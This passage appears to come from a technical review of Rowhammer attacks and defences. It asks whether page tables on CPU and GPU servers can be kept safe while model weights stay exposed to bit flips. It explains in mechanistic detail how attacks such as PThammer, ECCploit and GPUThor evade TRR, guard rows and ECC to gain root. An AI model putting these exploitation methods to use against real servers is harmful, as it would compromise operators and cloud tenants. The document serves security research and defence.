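A third position is that the trusted-kernel assumption is sound only for named hardware in a named configuration. Some defence designers already work this way. *PT-Guard*, by Saxena, Saileshwar and colleagues, proposes a hardware check on page tables. It assumes that the kernel's code runs correctly, but that an attacker can flip any number of bits anywhere in a page table. It limits the design to phones, laptops and desktops without ECC, because servers with ECC can store the data for such checks with less overhead.

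NVIDIA's advice to customers implies something similar, although it concerns practical risk rather than researchers' assumptions. In July 2025, after *GPUHammer*, the company said the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings", as The Hacker News reported.

The 2015 laptop tests show how specific the conditions may have to be. Among sixteen laptops of the same model, all eight with memory from one manufacturer had bit flips, but only two of the eight with memory from another did, so naming the model would not have been enough. Settings mattered too. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien could cause a flip in less than five minutes, but it took almost 40 minutes after a firmware update, which they suspected had made the memory refresh more often. GPUs also vary. *GPUThor* reports about five times as many flips per gigabyte on an RTX A5000 as on an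 RTX A4000, with error correction off on both.

A conditional assumption needs a date as well as a list of hardware, because its conditions can go out of date. A researcher could reasonably say that error correction blocked every known Rowhammer attack on an A6000 until *GPUThor* showed how to gain root access with error correction on. NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, passed the new advice on to its members, which is to use error correction together with an IOMMU and not to treat error correction as a complete defence. Saxena and colleagues note that defences designed for a certain number of activations can also become outdated, because bits in newer memory may flip after fewer.

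A conditional assumption depends on facts that are often missing. OSG noted that its pool had included two GPU models with the same class of memory as the cards in the attack, but that NVIDIA had not confirmed either as vulnerable. An operator can't safely conclude from this that those models are secure because, as Seaborn and Dullien pointed out, testing can prove that a machine is vulnerable but not that it is safe. In practice, a conditional assumption often means only that nobody has published a successful attack on a given configuration, not that the attack is impossible. It still gives other researchers something definite to test.

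The three views differ on six questions:

1. Can the operating system keep page tables away from the rows that an attacker can hammer, even when the attacker manipulates the memory allocator?
2. Can memory hardware prevent the flips, or detect them before the processor uses a corrupted entry?
3. Does protecting the host kernel also protect the page tables on a GPU, and can an attacker who corrupts those tables reach the host?
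4. How much can side channels reveal about where page tables are and when the system creates them?
5. Which ways of serving a model let an attacker run code on the same memory as the model?
6. If the kernel does fall, can weight checks or confidential computing still protect the model?

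## Can the operating system keep page tables out of reach?

The operating system decides what goes into weak memory cells, though it can't make them stronger. Most software defences against Rowhammer use this control to put page tables where hammering can't reach them, or where a bit flip can't do much harm. If such a defence works, an attacker could corrupt a model's weights but not the page tables, as the trusted-kernel assumption requires.

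### Guard rows between the kernel and user programs

Researchers have published at least three attacks on CATT, the defence that Yao and colleagues cite. CATT, which Brasser, Davi and colleagues presented in *CAn't Touch This* (2016), labels each page as kernel or user memory and divides every bank into a kernel part and a user part, separated by one unused row. Page tables go in the kernel part. Giving the kernel its own bank would have been simpler, but all its memory accesses would have had to queue for a single row buffer.

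The unused row takes up 0.003 percent of memory, because a bank commonly has about 32,000 rows, and the researchers measured no slowdown. They tested CATT with Seaborn and Dullien's exploit on three vulnerable computers, where it normally succeeded about once in 20 attempts. With CATT running, none of the roughly 3,500 attempts made on each machine over 48 hours succeeded, though about 175 on each would have at the normal rate.

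The same paper reports a test of a cruder approach, in which the computer looks for weak cells in advance and never uses the pages that contain them. This took at most 133 pages out of use on the three machines. But Gruss and colleagues checked several of their own systems and found that it would have blocked more than 95 percent of memory. Moving the page tables away from attackers is much more practical than avoiding every page with weak cells.

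CATT separates the kernel from user programs, but it doesn't separate user programs from each other. Gruss and colleagues exploited this in their attack on sudo. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in a shared cache, so sudo's instructions were in ordinary user memory. The researchers made Linux repeatedly load the instructions at new physical locations until they landed on a weak cell. They used a side channel to check the location. A bit flip then changed an instruction in sudo's authentication check. Unlike the 2015 exploit, this didn't require filling the memory, so the machine stayed responsive.

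The attack doesn't strictly contradict the assumption that the kernel can be trusted. But root can normally load code into the kernel, so the distinction between root and kernel access matters little to anyone who runs a model server.

A defence called RIP-RH addresses this gap by giving sensitive processes their own areas of DRAM. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of Rowhammer on ordinary operating systems, these processes can't share memory with others, since an attacker could hammer the shared part. RIP-RH doesn't protect the kernel. GuardION, a related scheme for ARM devices, isolates the buffers that peripherals access directly.

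The second attack exploits memory shared by the kernel and user programs. Some device drivers allocate a buffer as kernel memory and then map it into a user program to avoid copying data between the two. CATT places such a buffer in the kernel's part of the bank, but the program can still read it repeatedly. In *CATTmew*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used video buffers and buffers for SCSI storage devices. They placed these buffers next to page tables, hammered them, and gained kernel privileges on Linux 4.10 within a minute. The attack needed as little as 88 MB of memory, though at that size it succeeded only 6 percent of the time.

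Cheng and colleagues think the sudo problem is easy to fix in principle but this one is hard, because the shared buffers exist for performance. The buffers an attacker can use depend on the machine's devices and who has permission to open them, so a locked-down server may offer fewer than a desktop. Both attacks were public before Yao and colleagues cited CATT in 2020 as an example of a protected kernel.

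### When the processor does the hammering

*PThammer* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers can hammer a row next to their target without access to it, by making the processor do it. This undermines guard rows, which rely on attackers needing that access.

A program can't read the page tables, but it can make the processor read them by using an address whose translation is not in a cache. To hammer memory this way, the attacker accesses other memory that competes for the same cache space, which pushes out both the final translation and the page-table entry (PTE) it came from. The upper levels of the page-table walk stay cached, so the processor fetches only the PTE from DRAM, which activates its row. The attacker alternates between two addresses whose PTEs are in the rows on either side of a third row, and this hammering flips bits in the page tables stored in that third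 row.

The main obstacle was speed. Zhang and colleagues tested three laptops with DDR3 memory and found that hammering could cause flips only if each round took no more than about 1,500 processor cycles on two laptops and 1,600 on the third. With ordinary 4 KB pages, the attack mostly took 600 to 900 cycles per round on the first two and 900 to 1,400 on the third, so it was fast enough on all three, though not by much on the third. The first flip came within 15 minutes on average. The rest of the attack worked much as it had in 2015, with page tables filling 2 GB of the machine's 8 GB of memory so that a corrupted entry had a good chance of pointing to one.

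CATT may even make this easier. It packs the page tables into one part of each bank, so a page table is more likely to sit between two others. Zhang and colleagues couldn't obtain CATT's code, so they imitated its effect by packing page tables closely together in an ordinary kernel. They gained kernel privileges within three bit flips. This is good evidence against the idea behind CATT, though they didn't test CATT itself.

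It is also less clear how well PThammer would work on a current server. The team expected it to work on DDR4, because newer memory needs fewer activations and other researchers had already bypassed TRR. *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers have since bypassed it on DDR5. But bypassing TRR usually takes more elaborate access patterns, which page-table walks produce slowly. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an operator could detect the attack by watching for programs that map unusual amounts of memory.

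### Page tables that can only point downward

Another defence, CTA (cell-type-aware allocation), allows bits in page tables to flip but tries to make the flips harmless. *Protecting Page Tables from RowHammer Attacks using Monotonic Pointers in DRAM True-Cells* (Wu, Sherwood and colleagues, 2019) bases this defence on how DRAM represents data. A charged capacitor stands for 1 in some rows, whose cells are called true-cells, and for 0 in others, whose cells are called anti-cells. If hammering can only drain charge, a true-cell can flip from 1 to 0 but not from 0 to 1.

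CTA reserves the top of physical memory for page tables and uses only true-cell rows there. Imagine a computer with just 16 pages of memory, numbered 0 to 15, so that a PFN has four bits. Page tables occupy pages 12 to 15, and everything else is below them. The attacker has a PTE that points to page 9, which is 1001 in binary:

| Change to the PFN | Result | Page | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
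| None | 1001 | 9 | Data |
| Last bit flips from 1 to 0 | 1000 | 8 | Data |
| First bit flips from 1 to 0 | 0001 | 1 | Data |
| Both of these bits flip | 0000 | 0 | Data |
| Second bit flips from 0 to 1 | 1101 | 13 | Page table |

Changing a 1 to a 0 always makes a number smaller. An entry that points below page 12 will therefore still point below it, however many bits the attacker clears. To reach a page table, the attacker would have to flip a 0 to a 1, which a true-cell shouldn't allow.

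The change to Linux took 18 lines of code and caused no measurable slowdown on two test machines running version 4.4. In the worst case, the kernel has to leave a 64 MB block of anti-cells unused, which is 0.78 percent of the memory on an 8 GB machine.

All this depends on a physical premise, that hammering almost never flips a true-cell from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues took their figure from earlier measurements, in which only 0.2 percent of flips in true-cells went that way. They also assumed that one cell in 10,000 is weak. On an 8 GB machine with 32 MB reserved for page tables, an address is in the reserved area only if its top eight bits are all 1. The reserved area has room for 4,194,304 entries, so the expected number of entries that an upward flip could redirect to a page table is about

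8 × 0.0001 × 0.002 × 4,194,304 ≈ 6.7.

An attacker would need 58 days on average to find one of them. In a stricter version, untrusted programs can't use any page whose address is one flip away from the reserved area, so an attack needs two upward flips in the same entry. Wu and colleagues calculated that about one machine in 200,000 would then be vulnerable.

More recent measurements contradict the premise. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (Luo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2025) tested 96 DDR4 chips from the three major manufacturers, using a test board that gave direct control of the memory. According to the standard test, all the chips from two of the manufacturers contained only true-cells. With double-sided hammering, every victim row tested had flips in both directions. Flips from 0 to 1 needed about 25 percent fewer activations on average. Flips from 1 to 0 outnumbered them only under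 very heavy hammering, and then by only about two to one.

If a third of flips go upward instead of 0.2 percent, the calculation above gives about 1,100 exploitable entries, and the average attack time falls from 58 days to about ten hours. For the stricter version, the share of vulnerable machines rises from one in 200,000 to about one in eight. These are rough estimates that combine figures from different chips and still assume that only one cell in 10,000 is weak.

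Luo and colleagues left open whether the physical models were incomplete or the standard test for true-cells doesn't fully work on modern chips. They weren't studying CTA, but either would be a problem for it, because it relies on the same kind of test. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* has since offered an explanation that is worse for CTA. With single-sided hammering, a cell that flips from 0 to 1 when the attacker hammers the row above flips from 1 to 0 when the attacker hammers the row below. The direction of the flip therefore depends on which neighbour the attacker hammers as well as on the type of cell, and an operating system can't avoid the problem by choosing different rows.

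Zhang and colleagues had already found a way around CTA that needs no upward flips. Wu and colleagues had anticipated that an attacker might hammer page tables through address translation, and relied on the one-way cells to make the flips harmless. But a corrupted entry that points downward can still lead to other kernel data. Linux keeps a small record of each process's user identity, and CTA doesn't protect these records. Zhang and colleagues started 32,000 processes to scatter such records through memory, then corrupted PTEs until one led to a record, which they edited to become root.

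The attack took seven bit flips, though again in a simulation on an undefended kernel, because the team couldn't get CTA's code either. Starting 32,000 processes is also conspicuous. Still, the attack exposes a limit in CTA's design that better memory cells wouldn't fix. CTA stops a page-table entry from pointing to a page table, but the kernel has other data that is almost as valuable to an attacker.

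### Refreshing, spacing out and moving pages

Three researchers who worked on both CATTmew and PThammer later helped develop a defence, *SoftTRR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). It adds a software version of TRR to the kernel, which refreshes page tables before hammering can flip their bits. Zhang and colleagues report that it protected page tables from real attacks with little slowdown and little extra memory use.

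But software has little time to react. On the weakest type of DDR4 chip that Luo and colleagues tested, the first bit flip in a row came after an average of about 9,700 activations of each neighbouring row. Woo and colleagues give 48 nanoseconds as the minimum time between activations in the same bank of DDR5 memory. At that speed, 9,700 activations on each side take less than a millisecond. The kernel has to notice the hammering and refresh the page tables within that time, which shrinks as memory gets weaker.

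ZebRAM, from 2018, spaces data more drastically, storing it only in every second row so that each data row has a guard row on both sides. Since no two data rows are adjacent, it doesn't matter whether a program or the processor does the hammering, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PThammer doesn't defeat ZebRAM. However, half of memory becomes slow swap space, according to Di Dio, Koning and colleagues in *Copy-on-Flip*. That would be a heavy loss for a server that holds a large model in host memory.

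ZebRAM also depends on correct information about which rows are physically adjacent. Wu and colleagues point out that manufacturers replace faulty rows with spare ones elsewhere on the chip, so two rows with consecutive numbers may be far apart. A remapped guard row may protect nothing. CATT has the same weakness.

Di Dio and colleagues designed Copy-on-Flip for servers with ECC memory, which reports each bit flip it corrects to the operating system. To get a change past the usual kind of ECC, an attacker has to flip at least three bits in the same word. Attackers normally find these bits one at a time, and each discovery causes a corrected error. With Copy-on-Flip, when a page has its second corrected error, the kernel pauses user programs, copies the data to another page and permanently stops using the old page, so the attacker can't test a third bit there.

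Linux can easily move user pages by updating the PTEs that point to them. The hard part was moving the kernel's own data, which Linux normally can't do because much kernel code expects its data to stay at a fixed physical address. Di Dio and colleagues wrote about 600 lines of code that let Linux move the kinds of kernel memory an attacker could use to look for weak cells, including page tables. They estimate that this removed more than 95 percent of the memory open to attack. The slowdown was about 0.2 percent on a standard set of benchmarks but reached 11 percent on a web server at full load. An attacker could still crash the machine by hammering blindly.

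Copy-on-Flip protects user pages as well as page tables, so it would also move model weights off a page after that page's second corrected error. A threat model for weight attacks therefore couldn't cite Copy-on-Flip as a defence for the kernel while still assuming that the attacker is free to search for weak cells under the weights.

### Isolating whole virtual machines

Cloud providers have a simpler goal. They need to keep customers apart, and can leave each customer to deal with attacks inside their own virtual machine.

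Siloz, a hypervisor that Kevin Loughlin and colleagues presented in 2023, uses boundaries that already exist inside memory chips. Each bank consists of several smaller grids, called subarrays, each with its own circuits for reading rows. Hammering a row in one subarray doesn't normally disturb rows in another. Siloz gives each virtual machine its own subarrays, taken from every bank so that the machine can still use all the banks at once. The boundaries between subarrays replace guard rows, so the hypervisor doesn't need to leave rows empty between virtual machines.

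Citadel, described in *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024), works with smaller groups called domains. Its design assumes that hammering affects only rows within a certain distance of the activated row, and it keeps at least that many empty rows between domains. Small domains can instead share a single row, because a row doesn't hammer itself. If this assumption holds, activity in one domain can't flip bits in another.

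Sharing rows matters because the memory used by guard rows adds up. On the laptops that Zhang and colleagues used, one row across all banks held 256 KB, so four guard rows would take up 1 MB. That is negligible between two virtual machines, but guarding a thousand separate processes would take about 1 GB.

Citadel's guarantee covers bit flips caused by activity in other domains, but page tables can also be attacked from within their own domain, so they need further protection. If a process's page tables are in its own domain, the process can hammer them directly. A corrupted entry could then point anywhere in physical memory, since guard rows don't limit where entries point. If all page tables are in a kernel domain instead, a PThammer-style attack can make the processor hammer them from inside that domain.

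Virtual machines handle this better, because the hypervisor's own page tables confine an attacker who corrupts a guest's tables to that guest. The hypervisor's tables still need protection, but they take up only about 32 MB on a machine with 16 GB of memory in 4 KB pages. Adding four guard rows for every row of tables would bring the total to 160 MB, or about 1 percent of memory, and would put the tables out of reach of hammering by either the guest or the processor.

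That holds only if disturbance stops at the expected distance. Early Rowhammer studies found flips beyond the nearest row, and CATT's designers made the number of guard rows adjustable for that reason. Lin and colleagues list several newer variants, including ColumnDisturb, which works along the columns that cells share instead of between neighbouring rows and can affect rows in adjacent subarrays. ColumnDisturb therefore challenges the physical assumptions behind both Siloz and Citadel, although an attacker would need much more than scattered flips in another subarray to control a page table.

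For a model server, the value of this isolation depends on where the attacker is. If the attacker rents a separate virtual machine on the same computer, Siloz should protect the model's weights as well as its page tables. If the attacker's program runs in the same virtual machine as the model, it can still reach both. Weight-attack papers usually assume that the weights are exposed but the page tables are safe. That requires a boundary inside a single operating system, which CATT and CTA had trouble enforcing.

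### What an ordinary Linux server has

None of these defences appears to have become part of mainline Linux, so an administrator who installs every update still doesn't get a kernel that deliberately keeps page tables away from rows that attackers can hammer. CATT and CTA were patches for versions 4.6 and 4.4, and Copy-on-Flip and Siloz are research prototypes. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test CATT, CTA and RIP-RH in 2020 but couldn't get the code for any of them.

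Linux does have some features that make attacks harder, and one whose name suggests more protection than it gives:

| Usual behaviour | What it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only root can look up physical addresses | Finding the rows on both sides of a target | Attackers can use timing to find addresses in the same bank |
| Linux allocates memory in large blocks, often of 2 MB | Getting user pages on both sides of a page table | The separation breaks down when memory is nearly full |
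| Merging of identical pages is usually off | Moving a victim's page to a chosen location | Other kinds of memory massaging still work |
| Kernel page-table isolation | Reading kernel memory through the Meltdown processor flaw | Page tables stay in the same DRAM |
| The kernel logs corrected errors on ECC memory | Hammering unnoticed, if someone reads the logs | Kernel data normally stays on the affected page |

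The restriction on physical addresses dates from Linux 4.0, according to Cheng and colleagues. Gruss and colleagues count it among the early ad hoc defences against Rowhammer. Both teams used side channels to get around it.

Allocating memory in large blocks comes closest to CATT, though it is done for efficiency. *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) explains that page tables and user pages don't share a block unless the system has almost run out of memory. To use double-sided hammering on a page table, an attacker therefore usually has to fill the memory first, as Seaborn and Dullien did. Single-sided hammering can still work across the edge of a block. If a server keeps a large model in host memory, that memory may already be nearly full, which would save the attacker some of that work but leave less room for the attacker's own page tables.

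Kernel page-table isolation, which arrived in Linux 4.15, gives a program a reduced set of page tables while it runs, with most of the kernel's addresses missing. This limits what the program can look up, but it doesn't affect which physical rows hold the tables, so it isn't a defence against Rowhammer.

These defaults also cover only the host's memory, because NVIDIA's driver controls where GPU page tables go. For models that run on the processor, an "up-to-date" operating system provides the obstacles in the table and little else. A paper can assume that page tables are safe from bit flips only if it names an additional defence that the server actually runs, or relies on the memory hardware.

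## Can memory hardware stop or detect the corruption?

Memory hardware usually protects weights and page tables in the same way, because a memory chip has no information about what its rows contain. Hardware that stops an attacker from flipping bits in page tables should also stop the same attacker from flipping bits in weights. It is therefore awkward to justify the trusted-kernel assumption by citing such hardware or Copy-on-Flip, since both also hinder the weight attack.

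Hardware can refresh victim rows before they lose data, correct or report flipped bits during reads, or check that page-table entries match what the kernel wrote. The first two methods apply equally to page tables and model weights, but the third covers only page tables.

### Tracking the rows that an attacker hammers

TRR must monitor tens of thousands of rows in each bank with very little storage. According to Woo and colleagues, it typically tracks between 4 and 28 rows per bank, or selects some of the activated rows at random. During ordinary refreshes, the chip uses a little of the time to refresh rows near the selected ones.

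An attacker can fill that short list with decoy rows. TRRespass, by Pietro Frigo and colleagues (2020), hammered a larger set of decoys along with the real aggressors, so the chip often refreshed the decoys' neighbours and missed the victim. But TRRespass activated each decoy as often as each aggressor, which used up much of the attacker's time. Blacksmith, by Patrick Jattke and colleagues (2022), activated the aggressors more often than the decoys. It worked on more devices and produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte of DDR4 memory, according to *GPUThor*.

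Another attack, Google's Half-Double, used the defence's own refreshes to help flip bits. Refreshing a row also activates it, so when the chip kept refreshing the rows next to an aggressor, bits flipped in the rows beyond them. Saxena and colleagues describe this attack and note that JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, has acknowledged that the defences inside commercial memory can't stop every Rowhammer attack.

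Manufacturers keep their TRR designs secret and make them small to save chip area. A 2025 survey of 48 hardware defences, also titled *SoK*, found that designs combining a tracker with random sampling have generally been backed only by test results, not by a mathematical guarantee. Attackers have often broken these designs later.

TRR also helps explain why the first GPU attacks produced so few flips. In GDDR6 memory, the 32-millisecond refresh window contains about 16,800 refresh intervals of 1.9 microseconds. *GPUHammer* divided its activations evenly among 24 rows, 23 of them decoys, so it activated the aggressor about once per interval, or 16,800 times per window. The weakest cells that *GPUThor* measured on an A6000 needed about 12,300 activations, so *GPUHammer* could flip only cells with thresholds near that minimum. *GPUThor* found that TRR on these cards seems to act only about once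 every 72 intervals, which let it activate the aggressor about 110,000 times per window.

Known attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to TRR. In *ρHammer*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried standard attacks on recent Intel desktops with DDR4 memory and got no repeatable flips on 12th- and 14th-generation processors. The attacks failed because the processors issued the memory accesses too slowly and in the wrong order. After the team found a faster way to issue them, a 14th-generation machine produced a steady 2,291 flips per minute.

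Newer DDR5 chips have built-in error correction as well as TRR, but Phoenix, an attack that Diego Meyer, Kaveh Razavi and colleagues announced in 2025, still flipped bits in them. Like Blacksmith, Phoenix uses uneven access patterns that have to stay in step with the memory's refreshes. Its method for keeping them in step is the "self-correcting synchronization" in the paper's title.

### Giving the memory more time, or a counter for every row

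TRR has to fit its work into ordinary refreshes, so DDR5 introduced Refresh Management (RFM) to give the chip extra time. The memory controller, which is part of the processor, counts the activations in each bank and pauses after a set number so that the chip can refresh some likely victim rows. The chip still has to identify those rows itself, because the controller's count covers the whole bank.

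One option is to choose at random which rows to refresh. MINT, a design discussed by Woo and colleagues, randomly picks one activation in each group and refreshes the neighbours of the activated row. Suppose each group has 48 activations and the attacker always uses one of them on the same row. The chance that MINT misses this row in 1,000 successive groups is (47/48)^1000, less than one in a billion. If the memory is weaker and 500 activations are enough to corrupt data, the chance is (47/48)^500, about one in 37,000, and an attacker could try hundreds of times a second.

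MINT therefore needs smaller groups as fewer activations are needed to flip a bit, which means more pauses even when nobody is attacking. In simulations by Woo and colleagues, memory-heavy programs slowed by 1.4 percent when a flip took 1,000 activations, 7.1 percent when it took 500, and 17.5 percent when it took 250.

Per Row Activation Counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter, which the chip updates each time it closes the row. When a counter reaches its limit, the chip alerts the controller, which can keep working normally for up to 180 nanoseconds. The controller then pauses for at least 350 nanoseconds while the chip refreshes the victim rows. Decoys don't help an attacker much, because there is no short list to fill. According to Woo and colleagues, well-designed versions can protect memory whose bits would otherwise flip after fewer than 100 activations.

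The counters take up about 9 percent of the chip's core area, by an early Samsung estimate. Updating them also increases the time needed to close a row from 16 to 36 nanoseconds. Researchers disagree about how much this slows down a computer. In simulations, Woo and colleagues found an average slowdown of 14 percent with fast DDR5 memory, but only 2.2 percent at the slowest memory speed they tried.

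Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware*, applied the longer timings to real processors instead and measured an average slowdown of 1.06 percent on a standard set of benchmarks, with a maximum of 3.28 percent. This is better evidence of the slowdown on current machines, though the simulations suggest that it may grow as memory gets faster.

Some products, including some graphics chips with GDDR6X memory, already use Refresh Management, according to *GPUThor*. PRAC is optional in DDR5, so an operator can't assume that a DDR5 server has it. In May 2026, Woo and colleagues called its commercial adoption "uncertain". Wider use may not come until DDR6.

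### What ECC does with one, two and three flips

ECC memory stores check bits with each word of data and uses them to look for errors when it reads the word. NVIDIA doesn't publish the details of its error-correcting code for GDDR6, but *GPUThor* inferred from errors on an A6000 that each 16-byte word has one byte of check bits, which correct single bit flips and detect double flips. Engineers call this SECDED (single error correction, double error detection).

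In a common textbook version of SECDED, every bit in the word has its own binary label with an odd number of 1s. When the hardware reads the word, it calculates the syndrome, which is zero if no bits have flipped. Otherwise, the syndrome is the exclusive-or of the flipped bits' labels, which has a 1 in each position where an odd number of those labels have a 1.

Suppose that bits A, B and C have the labels 000000111, 000011001 and 000101010, and bit D has the label 000110100:

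| Bits that flip | Syndrome | Number of 1s | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000000000 | 0 | Nothing |
| A | 000000111 | 3 | Flips A back |
| A and B | 000011110 | 4 | Reports an error it can't correct |
| A, B and C | 000110100 | 3 | Flips D and reports a corrected error |

Two flips always give a syndrome with an even number of 1s, which can't match any label. Three flips give an odd number again, so the syndrome may match the label of a bit that was correct. The hardware then flips that bit too, which leaves four wrong bits in the word, but the error log shows a successful correction.

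These labels have nine bits because only 128 eight-bit labels have an odd number of 1s, too few for the 136 bits in a 16-byte word and its check byte. If NVIDIA does use one check byte per word, its code must differ from the textbook version. Even so, the A6000 behaved much as the table describes. Double flips caused error reports, and after the one triple flip the researchers found, the hardware changed a fourth bit.

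### Getting past ECC on ordinary servers

An attacker who wants three flips in one word faces two problems. ECC hides single flips from the attacker by correcting them, and an unplanned double flip may crash the machine. In 2019, *Exploiting Correcting Codes*, by Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, presented ECCploit, an attack that solved both problems on machines with server processors and DDR3 memory.

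Reading a word takes longer when the hardware has to correct it. The read took more than 500 times as long on one machine and about 1 percent longer on another, but both differences were enough to reveal a flip. A weak cell flips only if the cells above and below it hold the opposite value. The researchers used this to test cells one at a time, causing only errors that ECC could correct, and then to make several cells flip together.

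The codes on the two main test machines were somewhat stronger than plain SECDED. One failed to detect certain combinations of three flips in 16 bytes, and the other failed only with at least four flips in 8 bytes. ECC also made the search for suitable cells much slower. Finding 265 combinations would take at most a minute without ECC. With ECC, it would take six days if the attacker could time reads of single words, or eight weeks if the attacker could time only reads of whole rows.

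About 6 percent of those combinations were suitable for a page-table entry. Finding the first one took 12 hours or four days by timing, compared with less than two seconds without ECC. The delay is a serious obstacle for an attacker with brief access to a machine, but not for one who can rent time on it for a week.

ECC made much less difference once the search was over. Cojocar and colleagues repeated Seaborn and Dullien's exploit and gained access to a page table in 2.5 percent of attempts, about half the rate that Brasser and colleagues had reported without ECC. The failed attempts didn't crash the machine.

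The result depended on the memory as well as the code. Cojocar and colleagues bought ECC modules with chips from four manufacturers, and only one manufacturer's modules had flips that could defeat the codes on both machines. They also checked published flips from 14 ordinary desktop modules against the same codes, and ten had combinations of flips that ECC might not detect.

Software settings also mattered. On one Intel machine, Linux didn't set up error reporting correctly, so uncorrectable errors neither crashed the machine nor appeared in the operating system's log, and two flips in a word were enough for an attack. A paper whose assumption depends on ECC should therefore say what the machine does after an uncorrectable error, as well as what memory it has.

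ECC has failed on newer servers as well. Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, demonstrated Rowhammer attacks on servers with DDR4 ECC memory.

### GPUThor

*GPUThor* got past ECC on a GPU by causing so many flips that some landed in the same word. The researchers, at the University of Toronto, began by switching ECC off, or leaving it off, on four NVIDIA workstation cards from the Ampere generation. They hammered four banks on each card, spending 24 hours on each bank. The double and triple flips in this table are groups of flips within the same 16 bytes:

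| Card | Flips per GB, ECC off | Double flips, ECC off | Triple flips, ECC off | Result with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | Not tested |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | Not tested |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | Not tested |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 94 uncorrectable errors and 1 silent error |

*GPUHammer* had reported 16 flips per gigabyte on an A6000. *GPUThor*'s extra flips also made attacks faster when ECC was off. On the A6000, a normal program took almost 22 hours to gain root access with *GPUHammer*'s pattern and about one minute with *GPUThor*'s.

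The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, which was in their own laboratory, because the cloud provider didn't let them turn ECC on for the other three cards. With ECC on, hammering the A6000 caused about one uncorrectable error per hour.

Some press reports mixed up these experiments. The Next Web wrote that the attack had gained root on all four cards with ECC on. Both The Next Web and TechRadar presented the two triple flips from the A5000 as results with ECC on, and reported a reset every two hours on the A6000. The A5000 might well do worse than the A6000 with ECC on, since it had far more double flips. The researchers estimate that it would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes, but they haven't tested this.

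On these cards, an uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU, and nobody can use the card until it is reset. The researchers calculate that an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day, assuming each recovery takes 18 minutes. The card also replaces each affected row with a spare, but each bank has only eight. On the A6000, one bank ran out within 18 hours. The card then set a flag marking itself as defective, and any further faulty rows in that bank stayed in use.

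The attackers also had two ways to gain root on the host by corrupting a GPU page table. One uses the delay after a double flip, when the hardware has detected the error but the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops it. During that time, the GPU can still use the corrupted page-table entry to translate addresses.

The hardware also miscorrects the double flip, which leaves between 2 and 13 incorrect bits in the surrounding 32 bytes. The extra errors always appear in the same places for a given pair of flips, so an attacker can allow for them. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were suitable for an attack. Taking over the host took less than a millisecond, but it worked only with the IOMMU off and assumed that the attacker had already learned a kernel address through a side channel.

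The other way uses three bit flips that ECC corrects wrongly. The hardware doesn't report an uncorrectable error, so the driver never stops the GPU and the attacker has no time limit. The researchers gained root access this way even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable cells without triggering uncorrectable errors took about four days, and gaining control of the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes.

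The result with the IOMMU on depends on one triple flip on one card. This shows that ECC can't guarantee safe page tables, but it is little evidence of how common such flips are. The four banks contained only about 1 percent of the card's memory, so an attacker would have many more places to look.

With ECC on, page tables may be easier to attack than weights. A corrupted page-table entry only needs to last a fraction of a millisecond. A double flip in the weights does little more than cause a crash, because the driver stops the GPU almost immediately and the server then has to reload the model. An attack like *DeepHammer* would need several silent errors, and *GPUThor* found just one. The difference is smaller for floating-point weights, where a single flip can be enough. A paper that assumes weight flips get past ECC has little reason to assume page-table flips don't.

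The researchers tested 1 GB of memory on each of several other NVIDIA cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30 data-centre models, and found no flips. These cards may have better defences or less vulnerable memory, or they may need a different hammering pattern. The A100 and later server cards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it. But they still use SECDED-level correction, so a triple flip could go unnoticed if an attacker caused one. *GPUThor* didn't show that this is possible on an A100.

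An operator may be able to spot an attack from a sudden rise in corrected errors, but on the cards studied, the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A stronger error-correcting code could correct more bit flips, but it would need more memory and bandwidth. The existing code already takes up 6.25 percent of GDDR6 memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent.

### A cryptographic check on page tables

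PT-Guard, the design by Saxena and colleagues, uses normally empty bits in page-table entries to check whether the entries have changed since the processor wrote them to memory. It doesn't try to prevent flips.

An x86-64 page-table entry has space for a 40-bit PFN, which is enough for 4 petabytes of memory. A computer with up to 1 terabyte needs only 28 of those bits, so the other 12 are always zero. The processor fetches entries from memory in groups of eight, and each group has 8 × 12 = 96 spare bits. PT-Guard uses these to store a message authentication code (MAC), a value that depends on the entries and on a secret key inside the memory controller. It works as follows:

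1. When the processor writes a group of entries to DRAM, the memory controller recognises it by its 96 zero bits. The controller calculates the MAC and puts it there.
2. When a page-table walk reads the group from DRAM, the controller calculates the MAC again and compares it with the stored one.
3. If they match, the controller changes the 96 bits back to zero and passes the entries to the processor.
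4. If they don't match, the controller treats the entries as corrupted.

The kernel needs no changes. Some ordinary data also has zeros in those 96 positions, so the controller adds a MAC to that data too and removes the MAC when a program reads the data.

The secret key gives PT-Guard an advantage over ECC. An attacker who works out an error-correcting code can calculate which combinations of flips it will miss, as Cojocar and colleagues did, but can't do the same for PT-Guard without the key. A random guess at the 96-bit MAC has a one in 2^96 chance of being correct, though PT-Guard weakens this protection slightly by tolerating a few flips in the MAC. An earlier design, SecWalk, put a 25-bit code without a key in each entry and could reliably detect only up to four flips.

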